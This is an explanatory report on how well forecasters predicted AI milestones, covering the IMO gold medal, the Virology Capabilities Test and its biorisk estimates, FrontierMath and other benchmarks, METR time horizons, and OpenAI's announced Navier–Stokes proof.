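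The medal was a jump relative to the forecasts in the 2022 tournament. The change looked more gradual on Metaculus, where the median moved from 2043 to 2026 over three years. Manifold's price was also in the middle range on every date with a documented figure, although it stopped rising and fell just before the event. The result still surprised traders, who were at 26%, but much less than it surprised the superforecasters, who were at 2.3%. The log score penalty is 1.35 for a forecast of 26% and 3.77 for one of 2.3%.

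### How the rules changed the answer

The July results settled some questions about AI winning gold but not others. Christiano had written a long clarification for the main Manifold market before the 2025 contest. He would accept formal proofs or ordinary written ones, and a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The system had to exist before the contest and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. These terms addressed several of Tao's concerns, and under them OpenAI's result could count without official grading.

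The time limit was a bigger obstacle for formal systems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the 2025 problems and that ByteDance solved four. Both systems needed specially written versions of the questions and days of computing.

Small differences in wording also affected the price. A copy of Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* saved by early June 2025 lists the main market at 58% and the market on the 2025 contest at 45%. The main market's deadline was the end of the year, and some people thought a later attempt at the July problems might count. Christiano said that allowing such attempts would have raised his forecast only from 8% to 10%.

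Questions limited to public models were much less likely to resolve yes. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12% beforehand, with only nine traders. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* was meant to let as little information as possible pass from the contest to the model being tested, its creator explained. No public model came close to gold in MathArena's tests. But a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles later reported a gold-level score from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro, using extra steps around the model and no additional training. Whether a public model could win gold in July 2025 therefore depends on whether those extra steps count as part of the model.

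Metaculus required an open-source system, and neither winner was open-source. Just before the contest, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) listed medians of 21 June 2026 for an open-source system and 10 January 2026 for a publicly available language model. Comparing the 2026 median with a gold medal in July 2025 therefore makes the forecasters look less accurate than they were, because they were predicting something harder. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private wager on nearly the same terms, but its author had the open-source condition removed.

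The real-money question on Polymarket, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, drew 929 traders and about $1 million in trades. It relied on two outside bodies to confirm a win: the IMO Grand Challenge, an older contest for AI systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad, whose prize is funded by the trading firm XTX. There is no documented price from July 2025, but in the last recorded trades a yes share cost 0.1 cents, so traders were practically certain the question would resolve no. Metaculus forecasters had given the XTX prize a 17% chance of being won in 2025. By contrast, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which asked only whether an AI would win gold before the end of the year, resolved yes for mathematics.

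Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in 2021. The Grand Challenge required an AI to be open source before the first day of the contest, and he called that rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could keep a forecast from being judged true. He said his 16% was the probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

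## A virology test that AI passed years before experts expected

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents when a language model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The test already existed, whereas the forecasters who missed the olympiad result were predicting a contest that had not yet taken place. The median respondent said after 2030. A model had done it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

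### The test and the panel

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, built the VCT to measure how well people and AI systems can troubleshoot virology experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one language model's results on the test, says that the full version has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

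*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's format. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

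The forecasting panel had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. Most (78%) had doctorates. The institute found them through leading molecular biology labs, a consortium of engineering biologists, biosecurity think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Only the workshops favored people who follow AI closely, so the experts were probably better at judging a capability's consequences than at predicting when it would arrive.

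The main question was how likely humans were to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The panel then estimated this risk again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability. They also forecast when AI would reach these capabilities, and most experts expected this between 2030 and 2040.

The threshold for the VCT was the performance of the best of five teams of virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study refers to "matching" that team in one place and "outperforming" it in another. The difference would matter only if a model and the team had almost the same score.

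### What SecureBio measured

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME's *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely*. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, was already testing AI systems on the VCT, but the forecasters did not know this. In April, SecureBio reported that the leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialties.

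Beating most individuals is easier than beating the best of several teams, so these results did not settle the panel's question. Because the risk forecasts depended so much on this capability, the institute worked with SecureBio to compare AI with the teams directly. They found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team. They thought AI had probably also reached another capability on the list, strong performance on long-form questions about biological risk.

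AI may not yet have been able to do this when the experts answered. The institute's memo puts the achievement "in the months after they were surveyed". OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. OpenAI therefore had some version of the model during the survey, but most outsiders couldn't test it, and the released version may have been different. The o3 result doesn't show whether any model publicly available in February would have passed. AI reached the bar no later than about two months after the survey, more than five and a half years before the panel's median date.

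This was very likely a jump, although a median date after 2030 does not prove it. If a respondent thought the event was equally likely in any month, given that it hadn't happened before, a median at the end of 2030 implies a chance of about 1% a month, or 2% by the end of April 2025 and 9% by the end of that year. Some respondents may have put more weight on the early months, but to reach 20% by the end of April, they would have had to put two-fifths of the probability they gave to dates before 2031 into the first two months.

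### Uncertainty about the present

Most of what the panel needed to know about the VCT could already be measured in early 2025, whereas nobody in 2021 could have looked up the MATH score that Minerva would get in 2022. SecureBio had the VCT questions and was giving them to models. Only a score for teams of virologists was missing, and the institute could have collected that as easily before the survey as after it.

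Part of the panel's uncertainty was therefore about what existing models could already do, which people may overlook when a question asks for a future date. A forecaster who thought there was a 30% chance that an existing model would pass if someone tested it should have put at least 30% on the first few months, however slowly she expected AI to improve afterwards.

The panel also had less information than the MATH forecasters, who knew that the best model was scoring about 7%. SecureBio had not yet published any VCT results. The trend only became visible in May 2025, when Justen (2025) reported in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that the top score on the text-only part of the VCT had risen more than fourfold across 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Anyone who had seen those scores in early 2025 would have had good reason to doubt a date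 after 2030.

Respondents may have misjudged the virologists as well as the AI. The institute concluded that experts were underestimating current models, but nobody had measured how well the teams did on the test when the panel answered. Someone who expected a top team to get nearly everything right would have given a late date even with an accurate view of AI. The test is very hard for people. Justen found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists, so the virologists can't have got more than half of the questions right. Either error would make the forecast date too late, and we can't tell from the median dates how much each contributed.

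### The effect on the risk estimate

The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The late date helped to keep the first figure low. A forecaster's overall risk should be an average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it, weighted by p, the probability of the capability:

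overall risk = p × (risk with it) + (1 − p) × (risk without it)

If the risk with the capability is 1.5%, an overall risk of 0.3% implies that p, the probability of the capability, is at most 20%. It is 20% only if there is no risk without the capability, and about 8% if that risk is 0.2%. With risks of 1.5% and 0.2%, a forecaster who thought the capability was as likely as not would put the overall risk at 0.85%, and one who knew that the capability existed would put it at 1.5%. This check is rough, because the median answers to different questions can come from different people. But it fits the late median date and suggests that the 0.3% estimate relied on a belief about AI that was out of date within months.

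TIME's headline therefore multiplied the risk by five, which may be too much. Panelists who expected the capability after 2030 had to imagine it arriving by early 2026, and many may have pictured a world in which AI was progressing much faster in general and had other dangerous abilities too. The actual result might show only that this test was easier for AI than they had thought, which would justify a smaller increase.

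A later survey gives this doubt some support. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after SecureBio had published the VCT results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panelists were different, and some may not have known about the VCT, so the first panel might still have raised its estimate. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again.

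The study's 0.4% estimate comes from a different scenario than its 1.5% estimate, which is easy to miss because the abstract gives one soon after the other. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts may well have believed that the same measures would also reduce the 1.5% to 0.4%, but the 0.4% estimate doesn't apply to that scenario.

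### Written answers and laboratory work

A model that can choose the right statements in a written test may not be able to help someone at a laboratory bench. This weakens the case for raising the risk to 1.5%, which assumes that a high-scoring model would be useful to people who want to cause harm. It does not excuse the panel's forecast, which was about the test result.

SecureBio calls it "an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*). *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a preprint on the gap between them.

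Results from early 2026 depend heavily on the kind of task. Zhang and colleagues gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, including questions from the VCT. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. However, only ten people did the written tasks, and models alone often did better than the novices using them.

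In a trial in a real laboratory, the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. After eight weeks, about five people (6.6%) in the internet-only group and about four (5.2%) in the AI group had completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It would probably have detected a fourfold improvement like the one on written tasks, which would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group.

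Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict these results. The forecasters expected AI to help far more than it did:

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists had the most relevant laboratory knowledge and were the furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. They greatly overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. Since the VCT panel had expected too little of AI and these forecasters expected too much, a general tendency to underestimate AI can't explain both results. Both sets of forecasters may have thought test scores and practical usefulness were more closely linked than they are. People who doubted that AI could help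 in a laboratory would then have expected low scores, and people who had seen the high scores would have expected a lot of help.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. In that case, the median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%, roughly double the original figure. This hypothetical fivefold improvement in laboratory work raised the forecasters' estimate much less than a written test had raised the 2025 panel's. Laboratory success is more direct evidence of danger, so unless the two panels held very different views, the 2025 panel probably gave the VCT too much weight.

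The trial provides little evidence about newer models. The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. As with the VCT, a trial with current models could already exceed the 2030 figure, which would show that the forecast was too low.

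## FrontierMath and other benchmarks in an expert panel, 2025 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month. The panel is larger and has run longer than the laboratory trial. Its members have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, whereas the trial's forecasters expected too much of AI.

### The panel

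Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute looked for prominent experts whom a policymaker would be likely to consult.

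Each survey has five or six questions. Some ask for a probability, such as the chance that AI will help solve a Millennium Prize problem by a certain date. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They think there is a 50% chance that the result will fall between those two percentiles. Participants see past data and the resolution rules before they answer, and they write down their reasons.

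Experts get $2,000 a year for taking part and superforecasters get $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The AI Impacts survey of researchers offered no such reward. Even so, the median expert on the panel spent only 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed. The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts. When the institute compared them in pairs, 7.8% of the differences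 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%, so the low forecasts didn't come from just one kind of expert.

### Forecasts for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced on behalf of Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and nearly all are unpublished. Each problem has a definite answer that can be checked, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

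The original problems come in three tiers. Tier 1, a quarter of the set, is at the level of an advanced undergraduate or an olympiad contestant. Tier 2, half of the set, needs a serious graduate-level background, and Tier 3 needs a specialist in the relevant field. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, whose problems could take an expert weeks or months.

In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI would reach on Tiers 1 to 3 by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, but not 2026. They knew that the record in April 2025 was 19%. The outcomes below come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025.

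| Deadline | Experts' median | Experts' range | Public's median | Public's range | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% | 20–35% | 40% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% | 28–50% | 94% (September 2026) |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% | 36–65% | 94% (September 2026) |

Each range runs from the group's median 25th percentile to its median 75th percentile, so it shows how uncertain a typical member was and leaves out most of the disagreement between members. Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

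The experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was decent. The score of 40% was near the top of a typical expert's range but still inside it, and five points above the top of the public's range. Among the experts, the most optimistic quarter, with medians of 37.5% or more, came closest. The latest estimate on Metaculus' live question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was closer still at 42.4%, though it had only 22 forecasters.

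The forecast for the end of 2027 went wrong much faster. By September 2026, with 15 months still to go, the record was 24 points above the top of a typical expert's range. The institute had fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0% and 100%, to each forecaster's three numbers. The same kind of curve, fitted to the typical expert's numbers for 2027, gives only about a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more, so this result counts as a jump. The institute had named 90% as the level of saturation before anyone answered, so the threshold, unusually, was not based on the result.

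The same event was not a jump with the 2030 deadline, because the typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030 was 93%, which implies a chance of slightly more than 25% that AI would reach 90% by then. The most optimistic quarter of experts had medians of at least 90% for 2030, so they were right about how high the score would go. For 2027, the most optimistic quarter had medians of at least 70%. Some of those medians must have been higher, but as a group these experts did not expect saturation within a year or so.

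The institute reports that 23% of experts predicted saturation by the end of 2030, meaning that their median forecast for that date was a score of at least 90%. This is different from a 23% probability of saturation, because an expert with a median of 85% was not counted even if she thought saturation was 40% likely. Among the public, the share was 6%.

In their written reasons, several experts with high forecasts pointed to the rapid rise in MATH scores and to GPQA, a science benchmark that had saturated in under two years. One suggested that existing models might already score well over 30% if someone paid for enough computing. Experts with low forecasts thought that the easy gains were over, or that there was too little good training data for mathematics at this level. Some doubted that companies cared enough about the benchmark to keep improving on it. A mathematician was "deeply skeptical"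 that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, or two percentage points a month. Continuing at that rate would have brought it to about 55% by September 2026, still far below 94%. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2027 was also about 55%.

### Errors in the benchmark

The 94% score and the panel's forecasts almost certainly refer to different versions of FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI seems to have repaired most of them, because Tiers 1 to 3 still have 295 problems, down from 300 in the old version according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath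 Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. If a third of the original problems had wrong official answers, even a perfect model would have scored about 67%, which is below the experts' median for 2030. The actual maximum was probably somewhat higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer, and a model could make the same mistake as the problem's author. But it seems unlikely that any model could have scored 94% on the original set.

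Under the resolution rules set out by Murphy and colleagues, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute must have models tested on the April 2025 versions. If that is impossible, the institute decides how to resolve the question with help from at least three outside experts. Read literally, these rules could produce an official score much lower than 94%, which would make the experts' forecasts for 2027 seem more accurate than they were. The forecasters were trying to predict how well AI would do at this kind of mathematics, which the corrected test measures better.

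The errors also affect the comparison for 2025. With a third of the test's problems broken, a score of 40% could mean that the best model was solving about 60% of the sound ones. Part of the rise from 40% to 94% therefore came from Epoch AI's corrections, and the two scores overstate how much AI improved in those nine months. The errors don't make the 2025 forecasts any worse, because the 19% that the panel started from came from the same faulty test.

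Another possible problem is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has seen most of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 unpublished problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI withholds the other solutions as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch AI tested before the correction, solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. The second group is so small that the gap could easily be chance. On Tier 4 the gap was reversed, at 25% and 55%, so there is little sign that access to the solutions raised the scores.

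### LiveCodeBench Pro

In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the institute confirmed that the question would resolve at 33% or more. AI had therefore reached the experts' median for 2030 about five years early. Todd gives a higher record for the end of 2025, 53%, nearly four times the median expert's forecast for a year later.

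These percentages sound more precise than they are. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and a score of 53% would mean solving eight. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the record suggested.

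A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so it is an imprecise measure of AI's abilities. The small number of problems is less of an excuse for the forecasts, because they were about the highest score that any model would get. When many companies try a small test, one of them is likely to get lucky, so the forecasters should have predicted a higher score.

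The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters did much better than the median expert. They expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, and it had already reached 53% at the end of 2025. If they made a mistake, it was again about when the score would reach that level.

### METR's time horizon and the 2026 revisions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and judges length by how long a person needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR runs a model about eight times on each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

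P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, which works out as h / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The panel forecast the 80% horizon in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the three-hour result to April, presumably because he counts from the model's announcement.

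The public's forecast for December had already come true, and the experts' forecast implied only 18 more minutes of progress in nearly eight months. In October, Todd thought the horizon was on track for his own year-end forecast of six hours (range about five to nine), about three-quarters more than the experts' median.

The forecasts for longer tasks also look doubtful. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon reaches six hours this December, after doubling in the first months of the year, progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

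METR's time horizons are less certain than a test score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the best models now do so well on the tasks that the results increasingly depend on how they are analyzed. Correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% correction to the Mythos result would be 37 minutes, twice the gap between that result and the experts' median. A critique called *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. The panel was forecasting METR's published figure, so this objection mainly concerns what that figure means. The year-end result will also depend on which models METR has measured by then, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that it skips some releases and measures others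 late.

In wave 8, the panel again answered the original question of how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. On the question's scale, level 7 is a technology like credit cards, level 8 is like electricity and level 9 is like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's by only 0.07. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

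The superforecasters had started lower and moved about twice as far, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. No one can check whether the new figures are better, because the institute decided from the start that this question was too subjective to resolve. Of the wave 8 forecasts, only the one for the time horizon can be compared with results so far, and the panel set it too low within weeks of seeing the latest data. As of May 2026 the institute had not reported any update to the FrontierMath forecasts, so in practice they were one-off forecasts, even though the panel met every month.

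### One member's forecasts

Todd published his own answers, which he calls formal but rushed. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He probably meant the end of 2025 for the first, since that was the date in the panel's question and 32% would be unusually low for a year later. If so, his forecast was one point above the median expert's and eight points below the result. His 2030 forecast was far above the median expert's, and by September 2026 AI had scored within three points of it.

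On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average in every group on the panel but less than half the record that stood a year before the deadline. He counts both benchmarks as misses, with results far above his intervals. He says the METR horizon, the share of work done with AI's help, and the revenue of the leading AI companies are within his intervals.

Three out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster should expect if his intervals ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel's usually do. The count is also provisional, because the deadlines for the horizon and revenue questions had not passed when he wrote. He thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion a year may be too high. The stronger evidence against his forecasts is that both benchmark results were far from his medians in the same direction.

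Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found in a separate survey that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for benchmarks, including FrontierMath. Todd set both of his missed forecasts too low, even though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030.

He had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. One controlled test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), did find a wide gap. It gave five AI models 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. AI developers had by then announced solutions to several other open problems, but they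 often did not disclose how many problems their models had tried, or how much computing and human help each solution had taken.

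## The Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model stronger than GPT-6 Astra had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on the problem in the first week of September, whereas the test on the far less famous open Erdős problems allowed $300 per problem. Earlier forecasts for an AI result of this kind ranged from better than even odds before 2030 to a median date of 2054. Much of that range comes from forecasters predicting different events, because a proof, its acceptance and the award of a prize can be years apart.

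### The problem and the proof

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven important unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of these Millennium Prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. For a fluid whose density is constant and set to 1, they are

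∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side is the force on it, so this is Newton's second law. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed.

The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it develops a singularity, or blow-up, where the speed grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Viscosity works against a blow-up by evening out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalized sense, but nobody could show whether they stay smooth.

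OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that blow-up can happen. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks. The fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time, although the total energy stays finite.

The hard part was keeping the force f smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force it would need, but normally that force blows up too. In the flow that OpenAI's agents found, the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remainder, f, stays smooth.

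The proof does not show whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, since a fluid at rest would then stay at rest. As Howlett explains in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out when they state the problem because they assume it makes no difference. The official version includes it. The Clay Institute poses the problem as four statements, two that flows stay smooth and two that they can break down, and the agents proved both statements about breakdown. The official problem may therefore have been easier than the one most mathematicians had in mind, and forecasters who thought only of the unforced version had a reason to set their probabilities too low.

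### Four days in September

OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems and decided to try the model on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown said, quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Even people who had seen the model's internal test results did not predict that it would solve Navier–Stokes.

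OpenAI had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others try to prove that they break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first showed, in about 50 hours, that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

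A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

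The rumor was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who released the Riemann proof two months later. They had worked on closely related problems for about a year with the help of AI, building on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method for using the force term. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up when a force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster said he had asked OpenAI whether it trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

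Human mathematicians were clearly getting closer to a solution, whoever deserves the credit for the proof. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a lecture that Javier Gómez-Serrano gave about three months before the proof, describes "major conceptual progress" in recent years. Someone who followed the field had reasons, not reflected in AI benchmark scores, to expect a solution soon.

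### The researchers' median of 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054.

AI Impacts repeats most of its questions from round to round, so its 2023 round is a good guide to interpreting the 2054 date. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, including one their chart labels "Millennium Prize". Each researcher answered for only four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. If the 2024 round divided its tasks the same way, the 2054 date is based on the answers of roughly 100 people. They were experts in AI, and few are likely to have known much about research on fluid equations.

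Respondents had to say when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading, well-funded laboratory could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. They were to ignore whether any laboratory would decide to try. If the 2024 survey kept this definition, OpenAI's solution in September 2026 means that the task was arguably feasible by late 2025, about a year after the survey.

The Navier–Stokes question probably jumped from unlikely to resolved, although the 2054 date doesn't prove that the researchers thought 2026 was unlikely. That date comes from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgment calls. An averaged curve can have a late median even if a minority of respondents expect success within a few years. If the chance were the same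 every year, a 2054 median would imply a little under 5% by the end of 2026. For the averaged curve to reach 20% by then, it would have to rise only 30 more percentage points over the following 27 years or so, which is possible only if the researchers were sharply divided.

The researchers' broader forecasts had recently moved a lot. In the summer of 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. By October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 round had almost four times as many respondents and drew on six publication venues instead of two, but people from the added venues gave similar answers, so the change probably came from new opinions and not from a different mix of people.

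Dates for specific tasks moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the median date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The general forecast moved by 13 years after one eventful year, so readers should not have treated the earlier date as accurate to within a decade.

Researchers gave a later date for a Millennium solution than for machines that outperform people at everything. The dates come from different rounds, but they could both be right. People have solved hardly any of these problems, so a machine could be better than every human mathematician and still not solve one within a year.

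### What the expert panel expected

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, members of LEAP, the panel that forecast FrontierMath scores, estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. AI's help would count as substantial if five specialist mathematicians agreed that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

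In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast among 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less.

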